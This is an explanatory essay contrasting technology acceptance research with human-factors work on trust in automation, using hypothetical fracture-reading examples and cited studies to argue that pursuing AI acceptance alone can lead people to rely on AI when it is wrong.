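# Why maximizing AI acceptance can work against calibrated trust

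## Two research traditions and what each wants from trust

Technology acceptance research studies what makes people willing to use a new computer system. It developed largely in business schools, and one of its more consistent findings is that people adopt a system more readily when they trust it. Human factors research studies how people work with machines such as autopilots and factory controllers. Researchers in this field who study trust examine whether people rely on a machine when it is right and hold back when it is wrong. Researchers in both fields now study artificial intelligence (AI), but they want different things from trust.

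At a hypothetical clinic, an AI program reads 1,000 X-rays over three months, says whether each one shows a fracture, and is right about 900 of them. The clinic reports that its doctors followed the program on 90 percent of scans, and the managers call the rollout a success. But the same figure could describe very different results. If the doctors follow all 900 correct readings and overrule all 100 wrong ones, every patient gets the right answer. If they follow all 100 wrong readings and only 800 of the correct ones, they get 800 answers right, fewer than the program would have alone.

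In this literature, acceptance means a person's willingness or stated intention to use a system, together with their actual use of it. Critics of acceptance research argue that a fallible AI deserves trust in some cases and not in others, but a designer or employer who aims only to raise acceptance has no reason to distinguish between them. Pursuing acceptance alone can therefore make people more likely to follow the AI when it is wrong.

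### The Technology Acceptance Model

The field's best-known model began as a doctoral thesis at MIT. In *A Technology Acceptance Model for Empirically Testing New End-User Information Systems*, Davis (1985) wanted to help companies find out whether their staff would use a new system before investing in it. He had in mind software that employees were free not to use, such as a graphics package. Developers already tested prototypes on prospective users, but by Davis's account they mostly measured objective performance and did not ask whether people would go on to use the system. He proposed a "user acceptance test," which meant briefly showing people a prototype, measuring how motivated they were to use it, and predicting uptake from that.

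The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) describes the chain of causes behind such a test. A system's features shape two beliefs: perceived usefulness, the user's belief that the system improves their performance, and perceived ease of use, the belief that working with it takes little effort. Perceived ease of use also increases perceived usefulness, since a tool that takes less effort seems better. Together, the two beliefs produce an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable feeling about using the system. That attitude leads to an intention to use the system, which leads to use. Many later versions omit attitude and link the beliefs directly to intention.

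Davis took the skeleton of this from the social psychologist Martin Fishbein, whose model, as Fishbein and Icek Ajzen later refined it, fits in two lines:

intention = w₁ × attitude + w₂ × subjective norm

attitude = b₁e₁ + b₂e₂ + … + bₙeₙ

The subjective norm is what a person thinks the people important to them want them to do. The weights w₁ and w₂ vary with the situation. Each b is the person's subjective probability that an action will have a given consequence, and each e is how good or bad they consider that consequence. TAM replaces the long list of consequences with the two general beliefs. The critique depends on every b being subjective. If one doctor wrongly believes that the fracture program makes her more accurate and another rightly believes it, they have the same b, and the model predicts the same intention for both.

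The model predicted use well for something so simple. In *User Acceptance of Computer Technology*, Davis, Bagozzi and Warshaw (1989) followed 107 users for 14 weeks. Intentions stated after a one-hour introduction correlated at 0.35 with use 14 weeks later, so they accounted for roughly 12 percent of the variation in use. By the end of the period, intention and use correlated at 0.63, and perceived usefulness explained more than half of the variance in intentions. Ease of use had a small effect that faded, and the subjective norm had none. In two studies reported in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) also found that usefulness correlated more strongly with use than ease did, and suggested that ease may affect use mainly by making a system seem useful.

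The chain includes no measure of whether the system is right. In his thesis, Davis names better organizational performance as the purpose of installing a system, but he sets aside the link between use and performance "for the moment", reasoning that a system people refuse to adopt can't produce any gain. Davis and colleagues open their paper with the same thought, that computers "cannot improve organizational performance if they aren't used". That is true, and it may have been most of what a manager needed to know about software in 1985. In one of Davis's experiments, 40 MBA students judged two business graphics programs, and a person who makes a bad chart can usually see that it is bad. A doctor using a program to read an X-ray is worse off, because she would hardly need the program if she could always see its errors.

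### Trust enters by way of online shopping

The first well-known extensions of TAM to trust came in 2003, from researchers trying to explain why people would not buy things online. *Consumer Acceptance of Electronic Commerce* (Pavlou, 2003) cited a finding that more than 75 percent of online consumers abandoned their shopping carts before paying. A shopper had to send a card number to a stranger, over a network neither of them controlled, and hope the goods would arrive. Usefulness and ease of use could not account for this hesitation, so Pavlou added trust and perceived risk to the model.

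He tested it first on about a hundred students and then on 155 consumers who answered an e-mailed survey, a response rate of 9 percent. Among the consumers, trust was the strongest predictor of the intention to buy, with a path coefficient of 0.35. This means that, in the fitted model, intention rises by 0.35 standard deviations when trust rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same. The coefficients were 0.33 for usefulness, 0.12 for ease of use and −0.11 for perceived risk. Trust also had an indirect effect, because shoppers who trusted a retailer saw less risk and found the site more useful and easier to use.

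Gefen, Karahanna and Straub (2003) found a similar pattern in *Trust and TAM in Online Shopping*, which surveyed 213 business students about the last online shop where they had bought a book or a CD. Usefulness was the strongest predictor of intended use, with a coefficient of 0.40, followed by trust at 0.26, and the model explained 61 percent of the variance. This order seems to depend on experience. A companion paper by the same researchers, *Inexperience and experience with online stores*, found that usefulness and trust both influenced repeat customers, whereas only trust influenced people who had not yet bought from the shop. All of this evidence comes from surveys, and in the study of 213 students the researchers collected every measure at one sitting. They acknowledge that the causal direction comes from theory.

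The claim that trust raises acceptance therefore has decent support in this setting. Gefen and colleagues define trust as a set of beliefs about the vendor's integrity, benevolence, ability and predictability. They exclude trust in a technology because a technology has no integrity or benevolence to believe in. They also note that their respondents happened to choose trustworthy vendors, and they leave untrustworthy ones to future research. A quarter of the students had last bought from Amazon. Trusting an honest vendor a little more does a shopper no harm, so it is hard to see from such a sample how more trust could be bad.

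In the same study, guarantees, seals of approval and a telephone number had the largest effect on trust (0.37), followed by a site that looked and behaved like other sites (0.33). These features can reassure people who have no good reason to worry about an honest shop, but a dishonest shop can copy a familiar layout just as easily.

Pavlou argues that trust makes a shopping site easier to use because a shopper who trusts the retailer no longer has to monitor what it does and check every detail, so the purchase takes less time and effort. If the retailer is honest, the shopper loses nothing by skipping those checks.

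Researchers have since applied the extended model to AI. Kelly, Kaye and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2023), in *What factors contribute to the acceptance of artificial intelligence?*, reviewed 60 studies and found that an extended TAM was the most used theory. Trust was one of the factors that positively predicted people's intentions to use AI and their use of it. The reviewers want to help stakeholders find the variables that "maximise the technology uptake", which fairly describes the tradition's aim. They also report that most of the research relies on self-reports.

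### Human factors research and its accidents

Human factors researchers, by contrast, began studying trust through machines that people were already using. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the review that most later work on the subject cites, begins with two accidents. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it flew the aircraft into a crash. When the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. In the third case, paper mill operators trusted automation too little, rejecting automated controllers and losing much of their potential benefit.

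The idea that people trust machines in something like the way they trust each other predates this work on shopping. The engineer Thomas Sheridan suggested it in the 1970s, and Bonnie Muir tested it in the laboratory in the 1980s. In experiments she published with Neville Moray in 1996, people ran a simulated pasteurization plant with automatic controls. They used the controls they trusted and switched to manual operation when they distrusted them, much as an acceptance researcher would expect. They also watched the automation less closely the more they trusted it. This is the same saving of effort that Pavlou described, but here someone needs to monitor the system.

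Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the field its vocabulary in *Humans and Automation* (1997), which sorts people's dealings with automation into four categories. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, where people depend on automation when they should not and fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without properly considering the effect on the people who must work with it.

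An acceptance study would clearly show the paper mills as a failure. But it would show the A320 cockpit as a success right up to the crash, because the pilots accepted the autopilot and used it. This is the plainest difference between the traditions. Kelly and colleagues cite Parasuraman and Riley as well as Lee and See to explain why acceptance matters, but only for the harm that follows when people fail to take up a system. Both works are also about the harm that follows when people rely on a system too much.

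Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine as well as a person, which Gefen and colleagues ruled out. Their aim is appropriate reliance, in which people follow the automation when it is right and not when it is wrong. This requires trust to match what the system can do, which they call calibration, following Muir and others. They call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. On this view, a designer may have good reason to lower someone's trust, which a seller who only wanted to sell more books would not do.

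The two traditions share much of their psychology. Lee and See and Davis all draw on Fishbein and Ajzen, and they use nearly the same sequence. In Lee and See's version, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude in this sequence, and reliance is a behaviour. The traditions differ in how they assess that behaviour, since TAM is used to check whether a person used the system, while Lee and See check whether the person was right to use it.

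### Acceptance, trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Much of the confusion in this area comes from using the word "trust" for four different things: acceptance, trust, trustworthiness and reliance. In the clinic, a doctor shows acceptance when she says in a staff survey that she plans to use the fracture program next month, and then does open it. She has trust if she looks at an unclear scan and feels that the program will help her get it right. Trustworthiness is a property of the program, which has it if it finds fractures on the kind of scan this clinic takes, whatever the doctors there think of it. She shows reliance when she sends a patient home because the program found no fracture.

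Use, trust and reliance don't always go together. A doctor may open the program every day because the hospital requires it but ignore its output. Another may not much trust the program but still follow it at four in the morning with a full waiting room. Lee and See stress that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance, and sometimes an operator who trusts the automation has no time to engage it.

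In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026) review the evidence for such gaps in the case of AI. They distinguish actual trustworthiness, which is whether a system has the properties that would justify trust, from perceived trustworthiness, which is whether people think it has them. Engineers can work on actual trustworthiness directly. But people form impressions quickly and from limited cues, so they can find a safe system dubious or a poor one trustworthy. For example, making a system's workings easier to interpret should help people judge it, but the evidence on whether this raises their trust is mixed.

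In the standard account, perceived trustworthiness leads to trust, and trust leads to trusting behaviour. Everett and colleagues show that the last step can fail in both directions. In many studies, people say they trust an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the stakes seem high. There is less evidence so far of people relying on AI more than their stated trust would suggest, but this pattern is more worrying for anyone concerned about overreliance. In a cross-cultural study, people reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, but revised their own judgements about as much after the AI's advice as after a human's. A survey of their attitudes alone would have suggested that they were wary of the AI's advice.

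Some philosophers object that it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI at all. They argue that real trust requires a trustee that can feel good will toward us or be held to a commitment. Since a program can do neither, they say, we merely rely on it, as we rely on a chair. Everett and colleagues reply that people treat AI systems as things they can trust, however the concept should be analyzed, and that psychologists have to explain this. That reply seems sufficient here, because the attitude can change what a doctor does with a scan whether or not philosophers would call it trust.

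Measuring trust is a harder problem because many questionnaires meant to do so mix questions about the person's own attitude with questions about the system, such as whether ChatGPT is reliable. Answers about the system are still only the person's beliefs, so a clinic could collect high scores on every item and not know how often its program misses a fracture.

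## What it means for trust to be calibrated

If a clinic knew how often its program misses a fracture, it could ask whether its doctors trust the program the right amount. Lee and See break that question into three properties of trust: calibration, resolution and specificity. A doctor's trust can have one of these properties without the others, so she may trust the program about as much as it deserves and still follow it on the wrong scans.

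### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's capability. Lee and See plot trust against capability and show calibration as the diagonal, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the fracture program is right on 95 percent of wrist X-rays and 60 percent of rib X-rays. A doctor with good resolution trusts it much more on wrists than on ribs, while one with poor resolution trusts it only slightly more on wrists, even if she notices that it does worse on ribs.

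Specificity concerns what a person's trust applies to. With functional specificity, a person places different amounts of trust in a system's different functions and modes, so a doctor may rely on the program to find fractures but not to judge how old they are. With temporal specificity, trust changes as the system's capability changes from moment to moment. Lee and See include changes of situation here, which would cover a blurred image from a portable scanner. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) applies functional specificity to lawyers, who have a duty to check an AI tool's work in proportion to the task and the tool. To do that, they need to know where the tool is weak on each task.

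People can have calibrated trust without being suspicious. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who compared people with high and low scores on a scale of complacency toward automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, the more complacent people caught 53.4 percent of its failures and the less complacent people caught 18.7 percent. Lee and See suggest, tentatively, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to circumstances. One surprising result is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to treat high trust as a sign of poor calibration.

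Trust is hard to compare with capability because the two are usually measured in different units. If a questionnaire puts a doctor's trust at 5 out of 7 and a test puts the program's accuracy at 90 percent, it is unclear whether the two match. *CRiDiT* (2026) describes a testbed for calibrating trust while people use an AI system, which classed every session as undertrust before the first exchange, only because the two measures were not aligned. The paper also warns against using a benchmark score as the measure of capability, since a single number for general ability may not reflect how well the system does the task at hand.

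Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Calibration*, propose a sorting game that measures both reliance and capability as percentages. Players choose what share of the work to hand to an automated partner, which can sort 20, 50 or 80 percent of the pieces in time. The researchers published the design before they had results.

For an AI that gives answers, trust can be defined more simply as how likely a person thinks the AI is to be right. For example, if a doctor gives an AI an 80 percent chance of reading each of a set of scans correctly, her trust is calibrated if it reads about 80 percent of them correctly. This definition is narrower than Lee and See's, which treats trust as an attitude, but it allows trust and reliability to be measured on the same scale.

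To judge whether trust is calibrated on any scale, researchers have to know what the system can do. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) surveys 96 studies but leaves out experiments that only compared people's trust with and without an explanation. It argues that researchers cannot judge whether a rise in trust was appropriate unless they know the system's ability. The surveys that established trust as a predictor of acceptance would be excluded for the same reason.

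### Warranted trust

A doctor's trust can also match a program's ability by luck. Suppose she trusts a program because it has an attractive interface, and the program happens to be very good. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it (*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*). This doctor's trust is unwarranted, because she would have trusted a bad program with the same interface just as much. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a project with a large budget can afford both, so judging programs by their interfaces may often work.

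Jacovi and colleagues derive a test from their definition. Researchers measure a person's trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The more the person's trust changes, the more of it was warranted. The doctor who trusts the system because she likes the screen would trust it just as much after the change.

But the test could be unfair to a doctor who trusts the program because she has read a careful evaluation of it. If researchers secretly degraded the program, her trust wouldn't fall either, at least at first. Jacovi and colleagues accept expert evaluation as a source of warranted trust, so on their own account the test works only when the evidence a person relies on has had time to reflect the change in the system.

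Some researchers don't require appropriate trust to be warranted. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) examined 65 papers and found that researchers often define the same term in different ways. They call trust appropriate when a person's belief about a system's trustworthiness equals its actual trustworthiness, whatever produced the belief. In their example, a shopper trusts a website because it looks polished, and that trust may be appropriate without being warranted. Gefen and colleagues found something similar in their study of online shops, where a familiar-looking site raised trust.

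If a doctor trusts a program because of its attractive screen, and her trust happens to match the program's reliability, her patients do as well that day as anyone's. Why she trusts it starts to matter when the program gets worse, or when the hospital replaces it with a poor one that has an equally attractive screen.

### When accepting the AI's answer helps

Trust affects patients through the decisions it leads to, and a short formula shows which decisions are good ones. Let x stand for a case as the person sees it, including anything the AI displays about it. The AI is right on such a case with probability a(x), and the person working alone is right with probability h(x). She accepts the AI's answer with probability p(x) and otherwise gives her own. Then, over all the cases:

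expected accuracy = average of [p(x)a(x) + (1 − p(x))h(x)]

The same quantity can be written another way:

expected accuracy = average of [h(x) + p(x)(a(x) − h(x))]

In this version, the person starts with h(x), the accuracy she would have alone, and accepting the AI's answer adds a(x) − h(x), where a(x) is the AI's accuracy. Accepting therefore increases the number of right answers she can expect only where the AI is more accurate than she is, and reduces it where the AI is less accurate.

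Because the formula includes h(x), a person can judge the AI perfectly and still rely on it badly. Suppose a doctor knows that the program is right on 95 percent of a certain kind of scan, and believes that she is right on 98 percent when she is actually right on 80. She will overrule the program and do worse. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work that makes the same point, that appropriate trust depends on the person's chance of being right as well as the AI's. Operators seem to compare the two. Peters and Visser (2023), in *The Importance of Distrust in AI*, cite a finding by Lee and Moray that operators left automation unused when they trusted it less than they trusted themselves.

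Calibrated trust and appropriate reliance can therefore occur separately, although researchers measure them in largely the same way, as *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out.

The formula also departs from the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is to follow the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) objects that people learn only afterwards whether the AI was right. Fok and Weld imagine two loan applications with identical details and the same AI advice, where one borrower repays and the other defaults. By the usual definition, the bank should have followed the advice in one case and rejected it in the other, though it had no way to tell them apart. They would rather judge the strategy, and count reliance as appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person.

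Researchers still need outcomes from many cases to estimate a(x) and h(x). A doctor accepting one wrong answer is weak evidence of overreliance, but the evidence is much stronger if she repeatedly accepts wrong answers on a kind of scan she could have recognized.

Counting right answers leaves out the harm errors do and the effort people spend. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) model a person who can accept an AI's answer without effort or work through the task herself. Because accepting saves effort, she should sometimes accept an answer that is a little less likely to be right than her own. How much less likely depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

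Suppose a user gains one point for a right answer, loses half a point for the effort of doing the task herself, and is right 80 percent of the time when she does it. If she loses one point for a mistake, she should accept the AI's answer whenever it has at least a 55 percent chance of being right. If she loses nine points for a mistake, the threshold rises to 75 percent, because the effort she saves is small compared with the harm of a mistake.

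A doctor can also check the program's answer instead of starting from scratch. Checking is worthwhile when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the time it takes. If a missed fracture does more harm than a false alarm, she has more reason to check scans where the program found nothing.

Bansal and colleagues conclude that the most accurate AI is not always the best partner, because its accuracy doesn't help on cases the person would do herself anyway. This reasoning seems sound, but their training method has not yet improved actual results. They trained models to maximize the expected payoff of the person and AI together instead of the AI's own accuracy. The expected payoff usually rose, but the payoff calculated from actual outcomes fell on all four real-world data sets.

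### One hundred X-rays

Suppose a second clinic has a harder mix of scans. Of every 100, 75 are routine and 25 are unusual. On routine scans the program is right 95 percent of the time and the doctor 80 percent. On unusual scans the program is right 40 percent of the time and the doctor 72 percent. How many scans the clinic can expect to get right depends on which ones the doctor leaves to the program.

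| What the doctor does | Acceptance rate | Right answers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every scan herself | 0% | 78 |
| Accepts every answer | 100% | 81.25 |
| Accepts on the 75 routine scans only | 75% | 89.25 |
| Accepts on 75 scans chosen at random | 75% | about 80.4 |
| Accepts on all 25 unusual scans and 50 routine ones | 75% | 77.5 |

In the best case, the program gives 71.25 right answers on routine scans and the doctor gives 18 on unusual ones, for a total of 89.25, which is more than either could get alone. In the worst case, the total is slightly below what the doctor would get without the program. The acceptance rate is 75 percent in both cases.

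If a manager persuaded the best doctor to accept everything, her acceptance rate would rise by a third and she would get eight more scans wrong. Even a doctor who used the program too little, accepting on just 50 of the routine scans and none of the unusual ones, would get 85.5 right. She would accept half as often as a colleague who accepts everything and still get more scans right.

All this assumes that the doctor can recognize an unusual scan. If she can't, her best policy is to accept every answer the program gives, because it is right on 81.25 percent of scans and she is right on 78 percent. Being able to tell the scans apart lets her get eight more right in every hundred.

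Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which usually works but can fail on snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers recognize those scenes and override the automatic setting. Fok and Weld note that someone who knows only whether the photographer or the camera has been more accurate in the past can never get better results from the two together than the better one would get alone.

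Peters and Visser argue that more trust helps when people neglect a useful system, but that to avoid overtrust, people must also be able to identify reasons not to rely on it. At this clinic, a campaign to raise trust indiscriminately could take a doctor who ignores the program from 78 right answers to 81.25, but she has to know when to distrust it to reach 89.25. Peters and Visser propose that researchers measure trust and distrust separately, since a person can have a healthy amount of both.

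### Right on average, wrong on each case

Another doctor at the clinic gives the program an 81 percent chance of being right on every scan. Her estimate is almost exactly correct on average, but it is 14 percentage points too low for routine scans and 41 too high for unusual ones. Her trust is well calibrated in Lee and See's narrow sense, but it has no resolution or specificity. If she also puts her own accuracy at 78 percent on every scan, she accepts all of the program's answers.

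In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate this failure from relying on the AI too much or too little. They look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, since only those show whom the person followed. They then compare the person with an ideal decision-maker who follows the AI equally often but always on the best cases. They call the gap between the two discrimination loss. Any further loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and they call that reliance loss. If we apply this loosely to the X-rays, the doctor who accepts the AI's answer on 75 scans at random has no reliance loss, because 75 is the right number, but her discrimination loss is nearly nine right answers because she chooses the wrong scans.

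Guo and colleagues used this distinction to reinterpret an experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, so trusting it less on every question would barely have helped.

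The main analysis probably overstates the loss, because the researchers fitted their ideal decision-maker to the same data they used to evaluate it. They report that a more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

An average can also make a system look worse than it is. Jacovi and colleagues describe a model that answers yes-or-no questions correctly half the time, no better than guessing. If an explanation shows that the model does better on certain kinds of question, a user has reason to trust it on those.

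### An AI that is better on every case

If the program were right on 80 percent of unusual scans instead of 40, it would beat the doctor on both kinds of scan, and accepting every answer would give 91.25 right out of 100. She could expect to do worse each time she overruled it. If only right answers count, full acceptance is optimal whenever the program's accuracy, a(x), is at least as high as the person's, h(x), on every kind of case the person can tell apart, so the manager who wants a 100 percent acceptance rate is right when that condition holds.

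Being better on average is not enough to meet the condition. The original program was better than the doctor on average, by 81.25 percent to 78 percent, and accepting everything was still a mistake. Establishing that an AI now outperforms people across a whole task requires checking each kind of case separately.

The condition seems to hold, or nearly hold, in some experiments. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with an AI's help, and found that the AI consistently outperformed the participants. An ideal decision-maker with access to both the AI's answers and the participants' would have done only marginally better than one who always followed the AI.

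The doctor with the improved program will still accept almost nine wrong answers in every hundred. Under the outcome-based definition, each such acceptance counts as overreliance. Fok and Weld show how odd this is by imagining a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. If the person is unsure, they should clearly follow the AI, even if it later turns out to have been wrong.

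A doctor can accept every one of the program's readings without trusting it completely. If her trust is calibrated, she still expects it to be wrong on one unusual scan in five, so she can tell patients with unusual scans to come back if the pain continues.

### When the system changes

A person's trust can become miscalibrated when the AI changes and her trust stays the same. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical doctor whose AI predicts with 95 percent accuracy which patients will have to return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it about elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 percent accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. She now trusts the system slightly too little overall and too much on elderly patients.

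In an online game that tested the effect, players judged whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin that was right 80 percent of the time. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and getting the correct answer by other means earned nothing. Accepting every answer also earned nothing on average, so to make money, players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

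Halfway through the 150 rounds, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. Players did better if the update introduced no new errors. If it did, they did worse than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80 percent, because they had to relearn its weaknesses.

Ordinary retraining can cause this kind of disruption. When Bansal and colleagues retrained a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using 5,000 examples instead of 200, its overall performance improved. But it was still right on only 40 percent of the cases the old model had got right. In their five other comparisons, the figure ranged from 53 to 76 percent.

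Users may not look for such changes, because people tend to assume that an update is an improvement. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) reports this bias in participants who corrected a simulated agent's moves and then judged whether its new version was better. They showed the bias even though the researchers had told them that updates could make the agent worse. Participants were better at spotting harmful updates when they watched both versions in a situation chosen to highlight the difference.

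In spring 2026, many users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three separate changes, all of which the company had resolved by 20 April. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) singled out one made on 26 March. To reduce delays, Anthropic had set Claude to clear its older reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, Claude also cleared it on every later turn, which made it seem forgetful and repetitive.

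The underlying models did not cause the decline, and the changes that did cause it did not affect the interface through which other software uses the models, so someone who tested Claude through that interface would have missed it. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change reached a different group of users on its own schedule, so people saw very different symptoms. Two programmers who disagreed that April about how far to trust Claude Code could both have been well calibrated to the version they were using.

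## The argument against maximizing acceptance, premise by premise

An employer who wanted those two programmers to trust Claude Code the right amount would have to find out how well each one's version worked. An employer who only wanted them to keep using it could skip that step. Critics of acceptance research think that skipping it does harm, and their argument has five premises:

1. Acceptance studies take people's intention to use a system, or their use of it, as the outcome, and treat trust as something that raises it.
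2. People who apply these studies therefore look for ways to raise trust.
3. An AI's reliability varies from case to case.
4. What raises trust need not raise the AI's reliability or track it.
5. Once people trust an AI as much as its reliability warrants, more trust makes them rely on it too much.

The conclusion is that a designer or employer who pursues acceptance alone can make people follow the AI more often when it is wrong.

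### What follows and what does not

This conclusion is about what can happen. The premises don't show that it happens often, or that people get worse results overall when it does. Suppose a campaign to raise trust changes the probability that a person accepts the AI's answer on case x by Δp(x), and leaves both the AI's accuracy a(x) and the person's own accuracy h(x) as they were. Then:

change in expected accuracy = average of [Δp(x)(a(x) − h(x))]

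At the second clinic, the program is right on 95 percent of routine scans and 40 percent of unusual ones, while the doctors are right on 80 percent and 72 percent. One doctor there accepts a random half of the program's answers before the campaign and a random 60 percent after it. For every hundred scans, the number of the program's mistakes she accepts rises from about nine to about eleven. But her right answers also rise, from about 79.6 to almost 80, because the program is slightly more accurate than she is on average, so her patients are slightly better off.

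Her colleague already accepts the program's answer on every routine scan and on none of the unusual ones, so the campaign can only change what he does with unusual scans. If he starts to accept its answer on one in five of those, he gets 1.6 fewer scans right in every hundred. The campaign therefore helps the doctor who chooses badly when to follow the program and harms the one who chooses well.

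The third premise is also too weak as it stands. More trust leads to fewer right answers only if the AI does worse than the person on some of the extra cases she hands over as a result.

The premises are compatible with the findings of acceptance research, and the argument depends on the main one, that trust affects what people do. If it didn't, a campaign to raise trust could hardly cause overreliance. The argument is also not an objection to employers raising trust by buying a better program and telling the staff where it fails.

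### What acceptance studies measure

For example, *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (Choung, David and Ross, 2022) added trust to TAM and tested the result in two surveys. In the first, in late 2020, 312 students at a university in the American Midwest answered questions about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which nearly all of them had used. The model explained 52 percent of the variance in their intention to use an assistant. Perceived ease of use had the largest total effect on intention, at 0.63, followed by usefulness at 0.46 and trust at 0.32. A total effect adds up all the routes by which one variable influences another. Trust influenced intention through usefulness and attitude, since students who trusted the assistants found them more useful and felt better about using them.

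The four questions about trust in that survey covered whether the assistant served the student's interests, whether it protected their data and privacy, and whether the authorities kept effective control over the companies. None covered whether the assistant gave correct answers.

In the second survey, in April 2021, Choung and colleagues questioned 640 American adults about "smart technologies" in general, using quotas to match the population by age, gender and race. This time they measured two kinds of trust. Human-like trust covered benevolence and integrity, including whether smart technologies "care about our well-being". Functionality trust covered competence, including whether the technologies work well and are reliable. The total effect on intention was 0.36 for human-like trust and 0.42 for functionality trust.

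The questions about functionality come closest to asking whether the technology is right, but Choung and colleagues did not test any device to check people's answers. They also note that their results are correlations, and that another study found support for the opposite direction, in which usefulness leads to trust.

Their choice of outcome is typical. The supplement to a 2025 review of research on trust in AI counts what hundreds of studies treated as consequences of trust. Behavioural intention is by far the most common, with 144, compared with 32 for attitude, 25 for acceptance and only 13 for actual use. The closest outcome to reliance is following the AI's recommendation, with eight, but people can follow a wrong recommendation as easily as a right one. None of the twenty most common outcomes is whether people followed the AI when it was right and held back when it was wrong.

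The first premise is therefore well supported, although trust is often not the strongest predictor. An employer who took Choung and colleagues' coefficients at face value would work on ease of use first.

### From the finding to the advice

Information systems researchers, who study how organizations use computers, are particularly interested in the trust people feel before they know a system well. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review of how several disciplines think about trust, notes that these researchers distinguish this "initial trust" from trust based on knowing the other party well enough to predict its behaviour. One paper it quotes describes initial trust as valuable because it helps to "create a trustworthy first impression of a new system and encourage adoption". New users have seen few or none of the system's mistakes, so their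 first impression has to be based on something else, such as the maker's reputation or the look of the screen.

The advice is blunter outside universities. *Familiarity breeds trust in AI*, by the communications consultancy Edelman, draws on a 2025 poll in five countries and describes trust as one of the strongest influences on whether adoption speeds up or stalls. According to the report, people who use AI more trust it more, and those who trust it more adopt it faster. Reported trust ranged from 87 percent in China to 32 percent in the United States. A company that treats such figures as a sales forecast has a clear reason to want the American one to rise.

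The link between trust and adoption looks less simple in a larger survey. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* describes how University of Melbourne researchers, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. Two thirds used AI with some regularity, but only 46 percent were willing to trust it. Compared with an earlier study of 17 countries, conducted before the release of ChatGPT, people had become less trusting and more worried as adoption rose. At any one time, people who trust AI more may well use it more. But use can evidently spread while trust falls, perhaps because employers require it or because the tools are convenient.

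Even so, one of the researchers, Nicole Gillespie, calls public trust in AI and in its safe and secure use "central to sustained acceptance and adoption". Her mention of safe use shows why the second premise proves little alone. Nobody in this debate objects to raising trust by making AI safer, but there is worry about the other ways of raising it.

### Whether the models only describe

A defender of acceptance research can answer that critics are blaming the models for how people use them. TAM describes which beliefs go along with use and contains no recommendations. An epidemiologist can find that advertising makes teenagers smoke without endorsing cigarette advertising, and health officials can use the finding to reduce smoking. Similarly, a hospital whose doctors rely too much on a program could use the finding that trust raises use to work out how to lower both.

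This defence is right about the equations, since a coefficient of 0.36 between trust and intention doesn't show whether trust should go up or down. But when acceptance researchers explain what their findings are for, they usually want people to use the technology more. Davis designed his user acceptance test for the fairly neutral purpose of predicting whether staff would take up a system, but Kelly and colleagues wanted to help stakeholders maximize uptake.

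In their closing section on practical contributions, Choung and colleagues advise that AI technologies "should be easy to use, useful, and trusted". They say many people are likely to accept and use AI if designers combine these qualities with others that make it seem trustworthy, such as fairness, accountability, transparency, explainability and anthropomorphism (giving a machine human-like features). These five belong on the same list only because they can all make AI seem trustworthy. Fairness and accountability can also make a system more deserving of trust, and an explanation may help a person judge it, but a human-sounding voice does not make the answers more accurate.

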